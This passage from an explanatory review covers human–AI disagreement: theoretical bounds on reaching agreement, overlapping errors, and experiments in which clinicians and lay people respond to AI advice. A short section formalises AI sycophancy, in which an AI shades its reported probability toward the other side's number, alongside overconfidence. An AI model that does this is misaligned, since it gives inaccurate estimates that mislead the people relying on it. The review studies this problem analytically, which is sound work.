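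Ideal Bayesians with a correct prior would meet this condition, so it asks for less than Aumann's theorem does. Let ε be the largest gap that still counts as agreement, and δ the share of cases in which the two are allowed to miss it. Collina and colleagues prove that, over a long enough series of cases, two conversation-calibrated sides agree in at least 1 − δ of them after at most

1 / (ε²δ) rounds.

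If ε and δ are both 0.1, the two come within ten percentage points of each other in 90% of cases after at most 1 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 rounds.

The proof tracks squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. When the doctor replied 30% to the model's 60%, and 30% was right on average, the mean squared error on those cases fell by 0.3² = 0.09. Any round that leaves the two forecasts more than ten points apart in at least a tenth of all cases must cut the overall mean squared error by at least 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.001. That mean can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1,000 such rounds. Long conversations are therefore not wasted, since each of these rounds makes the forecasts more accurate.

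The two sides can also exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities. They agree when each estimates that the other's choice is at most ε worse than its own, and the limit falls to 1 / (εδ), or 100 rounds. However, this version assumes that both judge treatments by the same values, which Dr Parker and PE-TER may not do.

### What the bound does not promise

A thousand exchanges about one patient would be impractical. The bound is a worst case, and real conversations could be much shorter, but it gives no reason to expect agreement by the third message. It also covers only most cases in a long series, so it guarantees nothing about any particular patient.

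The bigger problem is that the doctor may not be conversation-calibrated. Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whoever it is paired with, but the algorithm can't be applied to a doctor. If she sticks to her estimate whenever the model contradicts her, or agrees with it because she wants to go home, her estimates stop matching the outcomes and the guarantee no longer applies.

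Even for the algorithm, the proof requires a very large amount of data. Once it allows for imperfect calibration, the limit doubles to 2,000 rounds and the number of past cases required is on the order of 1 / (ε⁶δ³), or a billion when ε = δ = 0.1. Loosening both to 0.2 reduces this to about two million, still several times the number of women in the German screening study. Fewer cases might be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

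Agreement also doesn't mean that the two have pooled what they know. Suppose a patient has a disease if and only if exactly one of two tests is positive, and each test independently comes out positive half the time. The doctor sees one result and the AI sees the other. Both estimate a 50% chance of disease, so they agree immediately. If they had told each other their results, they would have known for certain whether the patient had the disease.

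In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which both sides agree on the best action from the start and still earn very little reward. When the best possible conversation takes ten bits, such a pair can end up with a reward of about 0.03 out of a maximum of 1. Agreement can also break down later, and agreement that is sure to last can take longer to reach than sharing everything. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agreement does bring accuracy. Roughly, each side's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's. The two tests fail this condition because each is useless without the other.

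The outcome also depends on what the two sides tell each other. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem with three clues split between two agents. If the agents exchange only recommendations, they keep repeating what the first clue suggests and reach the wrong decision a quarter of the time, whereas exchanging exact probabilities lets them combine all three clues.

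Real AI systems don't report exact probabilities, though. Shi and colleagues describe two common distortions with one formula. If the evidence supports a probability *p* and the other side has just said *q*, the AI reports

1/2 + *c*(*p* − 1/2) + λ(*q* − 1/2).

A value of *c* above 1 means overconfidence, and a positive λ means a sycophantic pull towards the other side's number. Suppose *p* is 70%, which already takes into account everything the doctor's 30% conveyed. With *c* = 1 and λ = 0.5, the AI reports 60%, moving closer to the doctor for no good reason.

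Shi and colleagues also had pairs of language models solve mazes, with half the map hidden from each. For three of the four models they tried, including GPT-5, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. Correcting the probabilities against past results at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds. Some of that gain was easy to get, because the right move was down or right 97% of the time. For one small model, a crude rule based on this fact did about as well as the correction. No people took part, so the experiment supports calibration as a goal only for the AI's side of the conversation.

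### When errors overlap

Whether disagreement is useful depends on who is right when it happens. In the earlier example of 100 cases with independent errors, the AI was right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69%. That share rises if the person is still right in 80% of cases and the AI in 90%, but they make more of their errors on the same cases.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
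| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong (false confirmation) | 2 | 8 |
| Disagreements | 26 | 14 |
| AI right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |
| Best possible score | 98 | 92 |
| Agreements that are wrong | 2.7% | 9.3% |

The two accuracy figures are the same in both columns, so a hospital that looked only at them would see no difference. The AI makes ten mistakes in each column. The person disagrees with it on eight of them when their errors are independent, but on only two when their errors overlap. The most the hospital could gain over always deferring to the AI therefore drops from eight cases to two.

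The value of settling a disagreement is the chance that the hospital would otherwise have got it wrong. If the hospital would otherwise follow the AI, a perfectly accurate test would correct the decision in 31 of every 100 disagreements in the first column and 14 in the second. If it would otherwise follow the doctor, the test would correct 69 in the first column and 86 in the second. The test is therefore worth far more where doctors usually keep their own answer.

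Statisticians measure this overlap as a correlation between errors, which is 0 in the first column and 0.5 in the second. In the melanoma data it is about 0.17. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it was 0.41 on questions about topics such as deceptive AI and bias. Committees of people scored 62.5% and the AI scored 65.3%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when the two disagreed would have scored about 78%, or 87% if the errors had been independent. The errors of two AI models had a correlation of 0.60, so a person was a better check on an AI than a second AI was.

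Asking an AI to think differently from people does not seem to stop it from making similar errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. The researchers prompted the models to correct human errors, be contrarian or use other information, but the correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

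### Counting the same evidence twice

The errors of people and AI systems overlap partly because both often use the same evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this as a pool of clues from which each side draws some. Their overlap coefficient, λ (unrelated to the λ for sycophancy), is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. They assume that the person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, a mistake known as *correlation neglect*.

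They give an example in which a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, the second adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. In that case, a doctor who took the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would be far too confident that the patient had the disease.

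In the full model, everyone estimates a quantity, and the score is the expected squared error. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the precision of the shared prior, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence, and let *T* be their sum. The person alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI alone has 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). A person who uses the AI but neglects the overlap has

1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*².

The table shows this calculation for τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and λ = 0.7, which means the person already has 70% of the AI's clues. Lower values are better.

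| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.416 |

The weak AI makes the person worse. The middling one produces complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone, and the strong one does better without the person. But when less than half of the AI's clues are redundant, even a weak AI helps. When the overlap is above 0.75 (with these numbers), there is no complementarity at any level of AI ability.

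Amin and colleagues conclude that, as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person, unless people learn to use it better. This follows from their assumptions, but the last column shows that the result depends heavily on correlation neglect. Someone who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than the AI, although with the strong AI the advantage is tiny. They leave measuring λ in real settings to future work, so a hospital can't yet tell which row applies to it.

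### Missed or read differently

*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model that separates differences in what evidence each party notices (*attention differences*) from differences in how they weigh it (*comprehension differences*). An AI and a radiologist have an attention difference if the AI spots a nodule she overlooked, and a comprehension difference if both see the nodule but only the AI considers it dangerous.

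In Li and colleagues' model, a case has two features, only one of which reveals the answer, and nobody is certain which. The doctor first decides that the patient is healthy, and the AI disagrees. If the AI points to a warning sign she missed in the feature she relies on, she always changes her mind. If it relies on the other feature, she changes her mind only if she doubts her own judgment enough. Li and colleagues think this may explain an earlier finding that radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main difficulty is spotting the nodule, than for breast imaging, where interpretation matters more. This explanation is reasonable, but the two fields also differ in other ways.

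The distinction helps explain why some disagreements last. The German radiologists who rejected alerts had already seen the marked region, so most of those disputes were probably about what it meant. A biopsy or a record of how such spots usually turn out might settle them, but marking the region again probably wouldn't.

Li and colleagues also conclude that an opaque AI can be more persuasive than one that shows its reasons. A doctor who sees only the AI's verdict can't tell whether she missed something, and the possibility that she did may be enough to persuade her. The extra persuasiveness usually makes decisions less accurate, though it can help if doctors have been rejecting good advice to look competent. The effect on persuasion depends on the AI rarely reporting warning signs that aren't there, and if false alarms are the main problem, opacity makes the AI less persuasive.

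The AI's reasons can matter even when it agrees with the doctor. Suppose the doctor relies on one warning sign, misses it and calls the patient healthy. The AI detects that sign but relies on something else, and also calls the patient healthy. The doctor would keep her answer if she saw only the AI's verdict, but she would change it if she also saw what the AI had found and was good enough at judging which signs matter.

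### Which disagreements deserve a person's time

The size of the gap between a person's estimate and the AI's is a poor guide to which cases to send people for review. Suppose a doctor treats any patient whose risk is above 10%. If her estimate is 20% and the AI's is 70%, she would treat the patient either way, so settling the difference wouldn't change the decision. A smaller gap would matter if her estimate were 8% and the AI's were 12%, because whether to treat the patient would depend on which was right.

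Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, make a related argument about which parts of a case a person should assess. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one factor is

(relevance to the outcome)² × (variation in the person's judgment that the AI can't predict).

If an AI scores every research paper two points higher than reviewers do, the gap is large, but subtracting two points removes it. There is more reason to ask a reviewer when the AI gives nearly every paper a 7 while reviewers' scores range from 3 to 9, provided that those scores matter to the final decision.

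Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They split each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to predict the average reviewer score on a scale of 1 to 10. With human judgments on three aspects, their rule's average error was within 0.013 points of the error with all ten. With two aspects, choosing those with the largest predicted disagreement gave an average error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than their rule.

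The test has limits. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgments from old reviews and measured how well the rule predicted past scores, not whether anyone made better decisions. On these papers, the rule also chose the same three aspects every time (evidence, originality and significance), so an editor could have listed them without any mathematics.

The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it and the human signal hardly varied. A formula based on variation will always underrate a concern that is rare but serious. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance which questions a person must always assess, and giving a random sample of cases a full human review.

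## Experiments on people whose AI adviser contradicts them

Experiments measure how far people actually change their estimates when an AI contradicts them, while Bayes' rule specifies how far they should. The results look inconsistent because people reject good advice in some studies, follow bad advice in others, and do both in several.

### Ear specialists and trainees

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, tested 13 clinicians on 100 photographs of eardrums. For each photograph, the clinicians chose between a perforated eardrum, fluid in the middle ear, and neither. The AI was right on 95 of the 100. The clinicians first worked without the AI. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs in a new order, with the AI's answer on the screen but no explanation or confidence score.

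The clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. In the second session, the clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of these cases and were right 95.9% of the time when they did. They rejected it in the other 104 cases and were right in 31.7% of them.

These figures depend on the AI's accuracy as well as the clinicians' judgment. The published totals imply that the AI was right in 87% to 90% of the disagreements. The clinicians rejected about one in seven of its correct answers and about seven in ten of its wrong ones, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But because the AI was usually right, over half of their rejections were mistakes. Overall, the clinicians improved from 64% to 90%, five points short of the AI alone.

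| | Otology professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Right overall with the AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

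The professors deferred to the AI least often. With its advice, they scored four points below the senior residents, after scoring almost 14 points above them without it. When they rejected the AI's advice, they were right more often than the junior residents were, but they also had better odds, because the AI was wrong in about a fifth of its disagreements with professors and about a tenth of those with junior residents. With only three professors and 26 rejections, one person's habits could explain much of the difference.

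*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence points against it. Yi and colleagues suspect that it affected the professors, who changed some correct readings of "neither" to a disease in the second session. However, the professors accepted only two wrong recommendations, so following the AI can explain at most two of their 15 switches from right to wrong. Across all 13 clinicians, 33 of the 46 such switches were away from a first diagnosis that matched the AI's. As with the melanoma images, people seem to read some pictures differently on another day.

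Many of the clinicians may not have realised that the AI's diagnosis differed from their own, because they had made theirs three months earlier, did not have it beside the AI's, and took a median of three seconds per photograph. The 79.2% is therefore probably closer to how often people adopt an answer on a screen than to how often they give up their own earlier answer.

### Wrong labels and contrary outcomes

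In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested the expectation that a doctor who works with a faulty AI for long enough will start to disagree with it. They recruited 223 people online who said they were physicians. Each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

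Both groups responded to the drug identically, so the labels did not help predict the response. The drug worked moderately well in the first experiment and had no effect in the second. Afterwards, the physicians rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
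| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

After 60 outcomes, the physicians still thought the drug worked much better for the "high" patients. In the first experiment, how often they gave the drug did not detectably depend on their general attitude to AI or on how reliable they thought this AI was.

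Physicians who followed the AI's labels helped to hide its error. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover and 48% of the "low" ones, because more of the "high" patients got the drug. A physician who compared the two groups would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare "high" and "low" patients only among those she had treated, and she had treated fewer of the "low" ones.

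The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. A typical physician gave the drug to about 35 patients and withheld it from 25, and about 70% recovered either way. Physicians still rated the useless drug's effectiveness well above zero for both groups.

Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. They had not said whether anyone had validated it, the disease was unfamiliar, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A doctor who assumes the system was tested on thousands of patients may also think sixty are too few to overrule it. These reasons justify the treatment decisions better than they justify the ratings of how well the drug worked.

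The experiments also don't show that AI labels are especially powerful, because no physicians worked without labels or with labels from a colleague. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among internet volunteers in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (2025), without attributing the labels to an AI. Medical training gave the physicians little protection, perhaps because medical knowledge didn't help with this task.

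### Confident accusations and confident beliefs

People can also resist advice that deserves more trust. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 members of the public to judge whether written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. A fictitious AI had already rated each account from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same scale. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate.

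Participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's when it called an account a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it called an account true. The more confident the AI was that an account was a lie, the further participants' ratings were from its own. With the accurate AI, these departures made participants' ratings less accurate than the AI's. Given one true account and one lie, the AI's ratings would put them in the right order 90% of the time, compared with 76% for participants' ratings.

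Part of the confidence effect is arithmetic, because someone who leaves the slider in the middle departs by 45 points from a confident verdict of −45 but by only 5 from a hesitant −5. This doesn't explain why accusations met more resistance than verdicts of "true". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people presume honesty by default and that accusing someone of lying has a social cost. People generally detect lies no better than chance, but participants also tended to rate themselves as slightly better lie detectors than the AI, even when it was 89% accurate. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a reluctance to accuse people than of a general distrust of AI.

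Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected a first answer from participants, which Loconte and colleagues did not. They asked 377 Americans to estimate the chance that each of 160 people in photographs was over 21. Participants then saw a prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, from an AI that was right 76% of the time, and could revise their estimate.

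The table compares their revisions with Bayes' rule, using the AI's accuracy for each age group and treating the first estimate as well founded.

| Average first estimate of "over 21" | AI's answer | Average revised estimate | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 7% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |

People revised their answers too much when they had been almost certain and too little when they had been unsure. The large revisions are more reasonable than they look, because much of the near-certainty was unjustified. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time. When an AI contradicts a firm belief, people may wonder whether they misjudged the photograph.

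Even so, the average revised estimate in the first two rows stayed on the person's original side of 50%. These participants changed their estimates more than anyone else but, on average, still disagreed with the AI. Recording only whether each estimate was over or under 50% would make many of them look stubborn, even though the size of the changes would suggest they were easily swayed.

### When the AIs disagree with each other

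*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. On the collaborative questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer.

Teams switched to the correct answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed and one of them was right. If one AI repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other's correct answer in 64.5% of cases. Teams gave up a correct answer in over 10% of cases when both AIs agreed on a wrong one, compared with 1.7% of cases overall.

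The confidence scores did little to settle disagreements between the AIs. When teams chose an answer by these scores, they were right about half the time, compared with 92% when they relied on their own knowledge of the subject. Different developers had built the AIs, so a score of 90% from one AI did not mean the same as 90% from another.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice.

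| | Overall verdict only | With the two separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants who saw that the two verdicts agreed followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both situations, so agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. Participants could not have known this, and agreement could well be informative elsewhere. Both verdicts also came from the same underlying model, so they could easily have shared the same mistakes.

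In earlier research reviewed by Mishra and colleagues, people relied less on an AI when a second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. People may find a disagreement between two advisers easier to interpret than one between two parts of the same system. In either case, they need to know how often the advice is wrong when there is such a disagreement.

### Choices without a known answer

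Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas with no agreed correct answer, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group heard six actors, posing as fellow participants, give the same answer on a video call. Another heard a scripted "AI" voice give only its answer, and a third heard the voice add a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave an answer that people in a control group tended to reject.

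The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, and the AI that gave none influenced them less. But 56% of the spoken answers in the actors' group differed from what the same people wrote down privately, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that people went along with the actors in public, whereas the AI's reasons changed their minds.

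This is plausible, although the participants never gave an answer before hearing the AI. A match between participants' spoken and written answers suggests that they were sincere, but it doesn't show that they changed their minds. The comparison is also between one AI and six people, so it doesn't show whether a machine's reasons are more persuasive than a person's.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to think aloud about four difficult patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors had to decide how much fluid to give or remove and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. For three of the patients, they could see information from an AI, such as a recommended treatment, a risk estimate or what other clinicians had done for similar patients.

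The doctors often rejected the AI's plans, and they rarely accepted one that contradicted their own assessment unless it had led them to a new explanation of the patient's condition. But even the plans they rejected sometimes influenced their thinking. One doctor disagreed with a suggestion to withhold blood-pressure drugs and, while working out why, thought of a kidney complication that would justify giving them. Others kept part of a plan and changed its timing, for instance by giving fluids first and adding a second drug only if the fluids failed. Some began to doubt their own plan when they saw that almost nobody had tried it.

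An AI could also influence a doctor just by mentioning an option. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors who saw a mention of diuretics, which remove fluid, considered using them, and nine used them. Only one of the six doctors without an AI considered them. Counting accepted and rejected recommendations would miss much of this influence.

These doctors responded to disagreement much as the philosophers hoped they would. Nobody knows whether responding this way would have helped the patients, because the cases came from an old database of real hospital patients who had already received other treatment. Thinking aloud for a researcher may also make doctors more reflective than they would be on a ward at night.

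### Why some people hold firm and others give way

Four of the studies scored answers as right or wrong, so it is possible to compare people's final accuracy with the AI's.

| | Own answer first? | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues (ears) | Yes, three months earlier | 64% | 95% | 90% |
| Kovach and colleagues (faces) | Yes | 62% | 76% | 66% |
| Mishra and colleagues (cars) | No | – | 75% | 62–67% |
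| Gor and colleagues (quiz) | Yes | 43% | 59% (one AI at random) | 82% (with two AIs) |

Whether people seem stubborn or deferential depends partly on how often the AI is right when they disagree with it. The ear clinicians usually accepted the AI's answer but still rejected it too often. The physicians given useless labels would have been too deferential if the labels had influenced them at all.

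Only the quiz teams achieved complementarity. They even beat a hypothetical player who always picked the better of the two AIs' answers and who would have scored 78%. The organisers had commissioned questions that were hard for people and AI in different ways, so human and AI errors probably overlapped less than usual. The teams could also talk, and in 5.5% of cases they reached a correct answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first.

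Expertise makes people more willing to keep their own answer when an AI disagrees, but that helps only if they know something relevant that the AI doesn't. The ear professors resisted the AI's advice more than the residents did, and this lowered their accuracy. In the quiz, strong teams tended to rely on the AIs too little, some weak teams relied on them too much, and teams of middling skill came closest to the right amount.

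Studies seem to conflict on whether it helps to tell people how accurate the AI is. Loconte and colleagues found that people stayed closer to the AI when its stated accuracy was 89% rather than 54%. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, which hardly changed their behaviour. But the other half guessed 67% on average, so the true figure was not much of a surprise. Even those who had been told it put the AI's accuracy at only 68% when asked afterwards.

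A person's own confidence also affects how often they defer. Quiz teams that had no answer, or little confidence in one, adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. Adopting an answer in this situation is different from backing down, but a total count of deference includes both.

Feedback helped the quiz teams but not the physicians with the invented disease. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time in the early rounds and 75% later, although the themes of the questions also changed. The teams committed to an answer and then learned whether it was right. The physicians made no predictions that could fail, and had to notice across dozens of patients that two recovery rates were equal. Much of medicine is more like the physicians' task, since a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway.

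Seeing the AI's answer first also seems to make people more deferential. Xu, a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, found this among both lay people and physicians. For physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. But the order doesn't explain everything, because the people judging lies also saw the AI's verdict first and still moved away from its accusations.

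### What short tasks cannot show

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI gave its answer, the person decided, and the exchange ended. The results therefore show whether people gave way at first, but not whether the disagreement would have lasted if the two sides had exchanged reasons. Except for the quiz teams, participants also had little chance to learn how a particular AI tended to behave, as a radiologist might over a year.

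The tasks also ruled out much of what people would normally do before deciding. The ear clinicians worked from still photographs and couldn't examine the patient, test their hearing or ask a colleague. The people judging used cars had to answer "reasonable" or "overpriced", even if they would have wanted a mechanic to look at the car first. Nobody in these experiments would face a complaint or a lawsuit for overruling an AI that turned out to be right.

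Requiring a known answer also limits which cases an experiment can include. Yi and colleagues used only photographs on which two experienced otologists had agreed, and they had no other way to establish the correct diagnosis. This excluded the cases that experts dispute, where a lasting disagreement with an AI would be most likely and hardest to resolve.

Finally, the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong and on which cases, so the acceptance rates do not apply to hospitals. The ear clinicians rejected about a fifth of the answers that contradicted their first diagnosis, while radiologists in the German screening programme rejected about half of the alerts. Most women who attend screening do not have cancer, so even a good system will produce many false alarms, and the higher rejection rate does not necessarily mean that the radiologists were more stubborn.

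## Experiments on procedures for settling a disagreement

In most of those experiments, one person had to settle the conflict with the AI without help. An organisation can use other procedures, such as calling in a second person or having the AI defend its answer, and researchers have tried several. Some measured whether decisions became more accurate, but others measured only whether people felt they had thought harder.

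### A second person breaks the tie

In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI each judge a case separately. If they agree, their shared answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement is similar, but the tree clearly specifies who decides.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested the tree by re-analysing ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. Each dataset contained answers from people working alone and people with AI advice. For every case, they formed all possible pairs of people who had worked alone, used the second person's answer only if the first disagreed with the AI, and calculated how often the final answer was right.

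The tree was more accurate than people who received advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27, but in four of the datasets the interval included zero. Clinicians made about 30% of the decisions, and three of the four medical datasets showed gains below the pooled figure.

| Dataset | Gain over advised people (points) | Cases needing a tie-breaker | Tie-breaks per extra correct answer |
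|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 109 clinicians | 3.3 | 33% | 10 |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 | 35% | 7 |
| Colonoscopy, 10 experts | 2.2 | 20% | 9 |
| Colonoscopy, 11 non-experts | 1.1 | 25% | 22 |
| Criminal rearrest, 271 laypeople | 5.8 | 38% | 7 |

The last column divides the share of tie-breaks by the gain, giving the number of extra opinions needed for one more correct diagnosis. Ten for melanoma seems worthwhile. Twenty-two for the less experienced colonoscopists is harder to justify, especially as theirs is one of the four datasets where there may have been no gain. Berger and colleagues report that 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker across all ten datasets, but their table gives 20% for the expert colonoscopists.

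The tree's advantage over AI advice depends heavily on the tie-breaker's accuracy. Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. When the tie-breaker came from the top third, the least accurate group did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice, and the most accurate group did 5.6 points better. When the tie-breaker came from the bottom third, all three groups did worse than with AI advice, by 1 to 3.3 points. A hospital would therefore benefit from using its best diagnosticians as tie-breakers, who would see only the disputed cases.

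In three of 16 conditions, the tree also did worse than people whose AI explained its advice. It did better in 11 and about the same in two. The three where it did worse all involved fake hotel reviews, which people working alone identified correctly only 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI. People who are guessing add almost nothing as tie-breakers, but when they receive advice they can at least copy the AI.

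The biggest uncertainty is how real tie-breakers would behave. The people used as tie-breakers in the re-analysis had judged the case without knowing that anyone disagreed about it. A senior doctor called about a disputed scan knows it is difficult, and may look harder or guess that the AI is right. If she also learns which answer came from her colleague, she may side with the colleague. Any of these reactions could change the result, and only a live trial could show by how much.

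### Why the tie-breaker does better

The advantage comes from how disagreements are settled. When the AI contradicted them, advised people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

Advised people mostly kept their first answer, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from good advice. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend and judges the case afresh. A competent tie-breaker will probably get the case right if the AI did, but will often make the same mistake if the AI got it wrong, because people's errors overlap with the AI's. The tree does better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

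The 34% is partly an estimate. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to compare the two groups to infer how often people changed their minds. They set the adoption rate to zero for any case where everyone without advice agreed with the AI, which probably makes people look more stubborn than they were. The rate also varies between settings, and the ear clinicians accepted about six in seven pieces of correct advice that contradicted their earlier answers.

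Two formulas show how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that a person is right and *q* the chance that the AI is right, and assume that all judgments are independent. The accuracy of the tree is

*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the person, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with the AI.

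For an advised person, let *h* be the share of correct opposing advice that the person adopts and *f* the share of wrong opposing advice. The accuracy is then

*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*qh*.

In the running example, the person is right in 80 of 100 cases and the AI in 90. Both are right in 72 cases, and they disagree in 26. The table shows how many of these 26 disagreements each procedure would settle correctly.

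| Who settles the conflict | Of the 18 where the AI is right | Of the 8 where the person is right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised person, at the measured rates | 6.1 | 6.4 | 84.5% |
| Tie-breaker, at the measured rates | 12.8 | 3.8 | 88.5% |
| Nobody (the AI's answer stands) | 18 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Tie-breaker with independent errors | 14.4 | 6.4 | 92.8% |

The formula for the tree gives an accuracy of 92.8%, which would be complementarity, but it assumes that the tie-breaker is right 80% of the time even on cases that the AI or the first person got wrong. At the rates found in the data, the tree's accuracy is 88.5%, which is four percentage points higher than an advised person's and 1.5 points lower than that of the AI alone.

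Berger and colleagues also ask whether advised people fail because they can't tell good advice from bad or because they resist all advice. They borrow *signal detection theory*, which separates these two things with the formulas

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)].

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A *d*′ of zero means people adopt right and wrong advice equally often. A positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting advice, whatever its quality. The average rates of 34% and 20% give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were slightly able to tell good advice from bad and considerably reluctant to take either.

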